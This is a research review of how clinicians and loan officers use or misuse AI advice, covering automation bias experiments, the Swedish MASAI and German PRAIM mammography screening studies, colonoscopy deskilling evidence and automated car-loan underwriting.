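Some radiologists became more accurate with AI and others less. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the participants across 15 findings. On a scale of 0 to 100, the radiologists' average error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, and the effect of AI ranged from increasing error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Some of the variation in AI's effect is due to chance, because each radiologist read only 60 patients. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced error by about 0.5 points on average for the half who responded better to it and increased error by about 0.4 for the other half.

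A hospital could not easily have predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and skill without AI did not reliably predict the benefit. Someone who reads an X-ray badly by chance will probably do better on a second reading with or without AI, so measuring skill and benefit on the same patients would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring them on different patients. They recommend testing how each radiologist responds to an AI system before deciding who should use it.

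In data from all 227 radiologists, Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that how well radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy was a more useful predictor of how much they gained from AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better on this measure gained about half a percentage point more. This makes sense because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to accept help. Once Martin accounted for confidence, less accurate radiologists also gained more. But neither pattern was statistically clear among the 140 radiologists on Yu and colleagues' list, so a hospital shouldn't yet choose users on this basis.

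Martin also found slightly higher average accuracy with AI (90.6%, compared with 90.1% without it). This hardly conflicts with the main result, which measures errors in probability on two findings, while the accuracy figures count yes-or-no answers across 15. The gain is still tiny for a system that outperformed most of its users.

The accuracy of the individual AI prediction mattered more than which radiologist was reading. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel's probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points. AI errors this large were rare (371 readings), but they show that radiologists who give AI too little weight overall can still follow it when it is badly wrong.

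### Objections, and evidence from hospitals

The experiment took place outside normal hospital work, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, but lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

A more serious problem is that the AI outperforms most radiologists only when the panel is the standard. When the team used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI was better than only 43–48% of radiologists, down from 78%. By that standard, much of what looks like under-reliance could be reasonable caution. The finding that AI has no substantial average benefit is more secure, because its estimated effect ranged from a 3% reduction in error to a 9% increase across the alternative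 standards.

The experiment was also short. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that as people gain experience with an algorithm, they may come to trust it too much, learn to ignore it or get better at using it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed accounted for such changes. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of the conditions affected accuracy, but most of their radiologists used the AI for just 30 patients.

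CheXpert dates from 2019, and the 2026 studies by Martin and by Gao and colleagues reanalyse the old data rather than test a newer system. Research on other systems has had mixed results. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited chest X-ray reports drafted by a generative AI system scored 4.27 for quality, compared with 4.09 for those who wrote their own. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists and AI each became more accurate with the other's input, which is evidence against having them work separately. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of research on three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI help. Whether AI helps probably depends on the task and the form of the output, since editing a draft is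 different from adjusting a probability.

The best evidence from everyday practice concerns blood clots in the lungs, which can kill quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large US academic health system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and highlighted the suspicious area. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones.

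As in the experiment, radiologists differed widely. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the alerts agreed with the AI most often (91% of flagged clots). Agreement was 81% both among those who looked at few alerts and among those who looked at many. Those who looked at few may have been ignoring the AI, and those who looked at many may have been checking it closely, so the same rate of agreement can reflect very different habits.

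Death rates were roughly unchanged after the hospitals introduced the AI. This is somewhat reassuring about safety, but the researchers have not yet separated the effect of the AI from other changes there, such as a 16% rise in the number of scans.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and only 12% by the second. The data fit two explanations. Radiologists may have learned that these results were usually right, in which case many of the early rejections were under-reliance, or they may have started checking them less carefully, which would be automation bias.

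## Clinicians who follow wrong AI advice

Hospital records rarely show whether radiologists checked an AI system's findings before accepting them, but researchers can deliberately give people some wrong advice and test how they respond. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists. Wrong advice lowered the share of images they rated correctly by 37 to 60 percentage points, depending on their experience.

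### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Each radiologist read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for describing what a breast image shows. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the experiment.

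The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
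| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but how much is uncertain because the most experienced group had only five people. Those five averaged more than 15 years in the job, yet they still got over half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Wrong suggestions caused only part of the drop, because correct ones probably raised the figures in the third column. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists do alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly without help, correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40.

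Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the opening run of correct suggestions served to make the system credible. The run also gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. Under a standard rule for estimating a probability from a few trials, someone with no prior opinion adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, that person would estimate an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%, that the next one is correct. The radiologists' trust may have been reasonable given what they had seen so far, but only 70% of the suggestions for the remaining 40 images were correct.

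Sánchez cautions against applying the results directly to hospitals, because the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. If the AI had been wrong on 5% of images and the inexperienced radiologists had responded to correct and incorrect advice as they did in the experiment, they would have rated about 77% of images correctly, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate.

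However, participants might have responded differently if errors had been rarer. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may be even more likely to accept the next wrong one. Because its errors were so frequent, the experiment probably exaggerates the total harm that wrong advice does in practice, but it may not exaggerate the danger of each error.

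### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the English health service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI marks on the images. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% without AI and only 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer.

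Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the unaided share as 32 percent higher, but it was 32 percentage points higher, or 82% higher in relative terms. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A hospital that replaced its software with a second human opinion would still have some of this problem.

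### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

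Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3–19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

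These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. Only half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in the two groups consulted the chatbot.

The result suggests that a short course may not be enough to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that training is useless. Every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

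An earlier trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that doctors also make poor use of good advice from language models, like the radiologists who discounted correct predictions. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suspected that doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

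In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a second trial with planted errors. Seventy-two doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was wrong for every doctor in three of the six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from three different language models and shown as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval, 1.4–13.9).

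The doctors saw the benchmark scores and the individual ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. But a benchmark score is the same for every case, so only the individual ratings could have helped doctors decide which recommendations to doubt.

Both chatbots are well behind today's best models, which make fewer mistakes and so give doctors fewer wrong recommendations. But doctors won't necessarily be better at noticing the errors that remain, and those errors may be harder to spot.

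### Nurses and autism clinicians

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is also a small study, but it recorded both trust and behaviour. In it, 59 nurses and 9 doctors each judged 21 AI recommendations for fictional patients, 10 correct and 11 wrong. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

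Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted a decision as a rejection if participants didn't make it within 45 seconds. Excluding these timeouts, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, even though they gave these ratings before seeing the right answer. So they had some sense of which advice was bad, but often accepted it anyway. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this group-wide pattern doesn't prove that individuals recognised an error and then ignored it.

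Both versions of the study opened with four correct recommendations, but only 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong one. Overall, participants made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one.

The study is a poor guide to how often nurses follow wrong advice at work. Participants came from a paid online panel that supplied no proof of their qualifications, and the AI was wrong more than half the time. Participants also had to judge diagnoses, which many nurses don't make. By contrast, Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied fairly little on AI, and relied on it more when it was right.

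Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real case records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence was about the same either way.

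The second percentage comes from only ten decisions, six of them about the same child. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating the autism diagnosis in that child's record. Even so, only two of the six clinicians who saw the software's wrong suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of six who worked without the software.

Trainees were right in none of four decisions after a wrong suggestion, while fully trained staff were right in four of six. The trained staff did slightly worse with correct suggestions (9 of 16) than with wrong ones. Leroy and colleagues think experienced clinicians may be sceptical enough to reject good advice. That is possible, but one or two different answers would have changed the pattern. There is also little support for their conclusion that the software can help inexperienced clinicians, since trainees made the right decision 55% of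 the time with it and 65% without it.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* provides better support for that idea. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood disorders more accurately, but did not improve specialists' accuracy. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared. The people who gain most from good advice may therefore also be harmed most by bad advice.

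### What raising trust would do

If a hospital persuades its staff to trust AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad, signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such judgements, gives a rough idea of the result. In this model, a person accepts a recommendation if it seems plausible enough to pass a personal cut-off. Correct recommendations seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones seem more plausible than some correct ones. More trust lowers the cut-off, so staff accept more correct advice and more wrong advice.

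If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong recommendations, the acceptance rates in the nurse study put the averages of the two curves 0.97 standard deviations apart. A campaign that raised acceptance of correct advice from 84% to 95% would then also raise acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 75%. For every 1,000 recommendations, the mistakes would be:

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
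|---|---|---|
| Trust as in the nurse study | 82 correct rejected, 250 wrong accepted | 148 correct rejected, 50 wrong accepted |
| More trust | 25 correct rejected, 375 wrong accepted | 45 correct rejected, 75 wrong accepted |
| More trust and twice the separation | 25 correct rejected, 190 wrong accepted | 45 correct rejected, 38 wrong accepted |

With the less accurate AI, more trust increases the total number of mistakes from 332 to 400. With the more accurate one, the total falls from 198 to 120, so the campaign could be worthwhile. But while clinicians would reject correct advice 103 fewer times, they would accept wrong advice 25 more times. Patients would be worse off if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

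Both kinds of mistake decrease only in the last row of the table, because staff in that row have also become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A campaign might make them worse at this, since in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, employees who trusted AI more also checked its outputs less.

### Whether routine AI use erodes skill

Doctors can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they can still make the judgement themselves. The most direct evidence on whether AI weakens that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

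Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6–10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

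The drop has several possible explanations other than AI. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but also more often male, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

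The workload also changed. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before the introduction of AI and 1,382 after it, including those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study this size to rule out a moderate change, but the figures show no sign of one.

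If AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks and paid less attention on days without them. That would still be bad for patients on those days, but it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

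| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Adjusting for differences such as the patients' age, their rate afterwards was about the same as before they had the software, so they had neither lost skill nor gained lasting benefit. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls the evidence on long-term use reassuring.

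The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Norwegian trial excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which inattentive doctors may be most likely to miss. Its doctors also lost access to the software completely, while the Polish doctors continued to use it on some days and not others. And the inexperienced Norwegian doctors were still gaining practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

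All the doctors in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and those in the Polish study had each performed more than 2,000. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn the procedure with AI and never have to find growths without it.

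## A Swedish screening trial that let AI decide how many radiologists read each mammogram

A screening service can let AI decide how many radiologists read each image, which is a smaller decision than the diagnosis AI advised on in the experiments with planted errors. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this approach on about 106,000 women in southern Sweden. With AI, radiologists did a little over half the usual number of readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

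European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second may notice a cancer the first missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists to do these readings.

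### From risk score to recall

After each woman's X-ray, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to the AI procedure. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the image without any marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, each with its own score. When two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in that region. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

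Radiologists made every decision about recall, and two of them could meet to settle a difficult case. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump, information the program didn't have. Such symptoms accounted for about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. The program failed to score 0.7% of mammograms, and these got ordinary double reading.

Lång and colleagues' interim results, from the first 80,000 women, show why a second reader adds little for most mammograms:

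| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The table may make the program look slightly better than it is. It includes only cancers that radiologists found, and a radiologist who sees a low score may search less carefully. Cancers missed this way would appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

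### What the hospital left to the AI

The AI could not clear a woman or recall her. If it wrongly gave her a low score, she lost the second reader but still had the first. If it wrongly gave her a high score, the main downside was an extra reading. The hospital could therefore accept a fair number of wrong scores without much harm, as long as the remaining radiologist read carefully.

But the scores also influenced that radiologist, and the researchers wanted them to. They hoped that low scores would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and high scores less likely to overlook a cancer. This relies on the same suggestibility that misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But that doesn't rule out too much trust in low scores, which would lead radiologists to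 miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe.

Radiologists often overruled the program's strongest warnings. In the interim data, they recalled 189 of the 490 women it flagged as extra high risk, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised total recalls by 35%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found a similar pattern in the whole trial and consider it a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists. They are probably right, but that depends on how many of the women who were not recalled turned out to have cancer later.

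### The evidence before the trial

The hospital had some reason to trust the scores. The developers had trained and tested the program on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. When researchers ran the same version on old mammograms, it gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45% of interval cancers. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes a similar test of an earlier version on mammograms from 461 Swedish women who later had an interval cancer.

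Testing a program on old mammograms shows which images it would flag, but not how radiologists would respond. Earlier software for marking mammograms had raised costs and false alarms so much that its use could not be justified. Before MASAI, no one had published a randomised trial of the newer AI software.

The team therefore planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Screening in the region normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the team could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

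### More cancers found with fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, covering two years of follow-up, in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with Hernström and colleagues' figures and the interval cancer counts in Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*.

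| | AI procedure | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44%, both in the interim results and in the whole trial. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. Assuming 50 readings an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

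Sensitivity in the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). The increase of nearly seven percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity as much as finding dangerous ones. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused any trouble.

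The trial tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together. The increase in cancers found presumably came from the scores and marks, since removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so a service that used the AI only to cut readings might not find more cancers.

AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening in the interim results and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference grew because radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned which of the women they had recalled had cancer, but the increase could also be due to chance.

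### What a non-inferiority trial can establish

MASAI mainly tested whether the AI procedure would lead to more interval cancers. No trial can prove that two procedures are exactly equal, so the researchers decided in advance that up to 20% more interval cancers would be acceptable, taking into account the work that the procedure would save. A trial with this design is called a non-inferiority trial.

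There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval, 0.65–1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so the AI procedure met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. The range also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The results are compatible with anything from about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women with AI to about three more.

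The procedure passed only narrowly. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the range would have reached about 1.33, and the trial would not have ruled out a 20% increase. The result offers little reassurance to someone who considers even a 10% increase unacceptable.

The difference in interval cancers was not significant, so Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* goes too far in calling the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38, compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

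### A German study in which radiologists chose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. A program called Vara MG tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also flagged the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, but hid those flags at first. If a radiologist called one of these mammograms normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

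With this order, radiologists commit to a judgment before they see a warning, so the warning can't replace their own search. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some. The study couldn't determine how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

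In PRAIM, radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI program, which makes the results harder to interpret than MASAI's. MASAI used random assignment, which makes two groups alike apart from chance differences. Some radiologists in PRAIM used the AI program to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The control group therefore contained more suspicious mammograms, and so more cancers to find.

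The radiologists' reasons were largely practical. For part of the study, the AI program couldn't enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and radiologists who used different programs had trouble sharing their notes on an image. The radiologists' choices are therefore a poor measure of how much they trusted the AI.

After discovering this habit, the researchers changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to mammograms that a given pair of radiologists was about equally likely to read with or without AI, taking the "normal" tag into account. The adjustment made a large difference:

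| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |

AI appears to cause many more recalls without the adjustment and slightly fewer with it. The researchers tested the method in several ways, including a comparison in which AI should have made no difference, and it made almost none. But weighting can balance only the factors that researchers have measured. A radiologist might have preferred the AI program when tired, for instance. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that makes the program, describe their findings as unbiased, but an observational study can't guarantee that.

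They also calculated what would have happened if no one had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but they would have missed 20 cancers that they found among those mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a Norwegian study of 30,724 old examinations, where human reading would have fallen by about 70% and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. Leaving low-scoring mammograms to AI alone is close to the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays. It requires much more trust than MASAI did, because no radiologist would read a woman's mammogram if the AI wrongly gave it a low score.

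### Objections to relying on the Swedish results

MASAI involved one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists in one part of Sweden. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* quotes an outside assessment that raises these limits and notes that the trial recorded no data on ethnicity. PRAIM partly addresses the concern, since it found more cancers with AI in another country, using a different product and five makes of machine. But PRAIM never reduced the number of readers, so it can't confirm that single reading is safe elsewhere.

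An AI program's scores can change meaning when it moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. Live mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's cut-offs. Even in MASAI, only 7.2% of mammograms got a score of 10, although the developers had set the scale to give that score to about 10%. A badly set cut-off would waste radiologists' time or leave risky mammograms with a single reader.

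Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the trial barred those with under two years from reading alone. A service with many junior radiologists can't assume it would get the same results, because wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

A more serious worry is overdiagnosis, which means finding and needlessly treating a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The AI procedure found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 under double reading. Hernström and colleagues point out that about half of the extra ones were high-grade and none were of the lowest grade. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive, although the procedure also found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16, compared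 with 6).

An expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, 2026). The next round of screening should provide better evidence. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women from the AI group should have fewer of them next time.

The trial has no data on deaths from breast cancer either. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute because they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, but MASAI did not show a clear reduction in them. That matters a great deal to a screening service that hopes to save lives, but less to one that wants to save radiologists' time, which needs only evidence that the procedure is not much worse. Neither service can yet tell from the trial whether the program is worth its price.

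### Which screening programmes use it

Several Swedish regions had introduced AI-supported mammography by 2026, and more were expected to follow, according to Nordic Life Science. Värmland started in 2022, a year before MASAI's first results. *Region Värmland*, published by Sectra, which supplies the region's imaging software, says that one radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms there and that a shortage of radiologists was the main reason for adopting AI. National guidance has been slower. A preliminary study on how the National Board of Health and Welfare could develop guidelines for such technology was scheduled to end in April 2026, according to AI Sweden.

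The UK is still testing the idea in a trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years at 30 sites. The health service began inviting them in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Two specialists now check each mammogram, and the trial will examine whether most need only one. Ireland's screening service, which has missed its targets three years running, was still consulting AI companies in October 2026 before deciding whether to buy anything, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

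## Loan officers who can overrule a credit model

The Swedish hospital kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, but a large US car lender let a machine decide half of its loan applications alone. The machine's loans made more money than the human staff's. Yet a small-business lender in eastern China that had handed all its decisions to AI later hired loan officers who could overrule it, and their changes seem to have raised profits slightly. Whether an override raises profits depends on whether the officer has relevant information that the model lacks, and on whether the officer has other motives for approving the loan.

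### Car loans decided by a machine or a person

The car lender buys loans from more than 4,000 dealers and bids against other lenders for them. In 2013 it introduced a system that approves and prices loans without human involvement. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied an experiment in which the lender randomly assigned each application to either this system or an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. The experiment covered about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

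Loans underwritten by humans had an average profitability of 26.4%. For loans underwritten by the machine, average profitability was 2.7 percentage points higher (a 10.2% relative increase) and the default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower (a 6.8% relative decrease).

Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more, since the machine's interest rates averaged 0.44 points higher. The 10% gain is also in profit per loan, and the lender's total profit may not have risen as much because higher rates may have lost it some bids.

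### Incentives and complicated applications

The machine's advantage was especially large where human underwriters had a reason to bend the rules. If a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the bid therefore had a motive to set a risky borrower's loan just below that limit.

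Jansen and colleagues found signs of this. Just below the line, the borrowers whom people approved had lower credit scores and more debt relative to their income, so they should have paid more. But within one point of the line, human underwriters charged less than the machine did, by about 0.44 points below the line and only 0.17 points above it. After three years, the machine's loans just below the line had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans. The machine's profit advantage there was 7.5 points, compared with 2.7 overall.

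Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that an employee's interests differ from the employer's. These underwriters had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so distrust of AI was not a cause.

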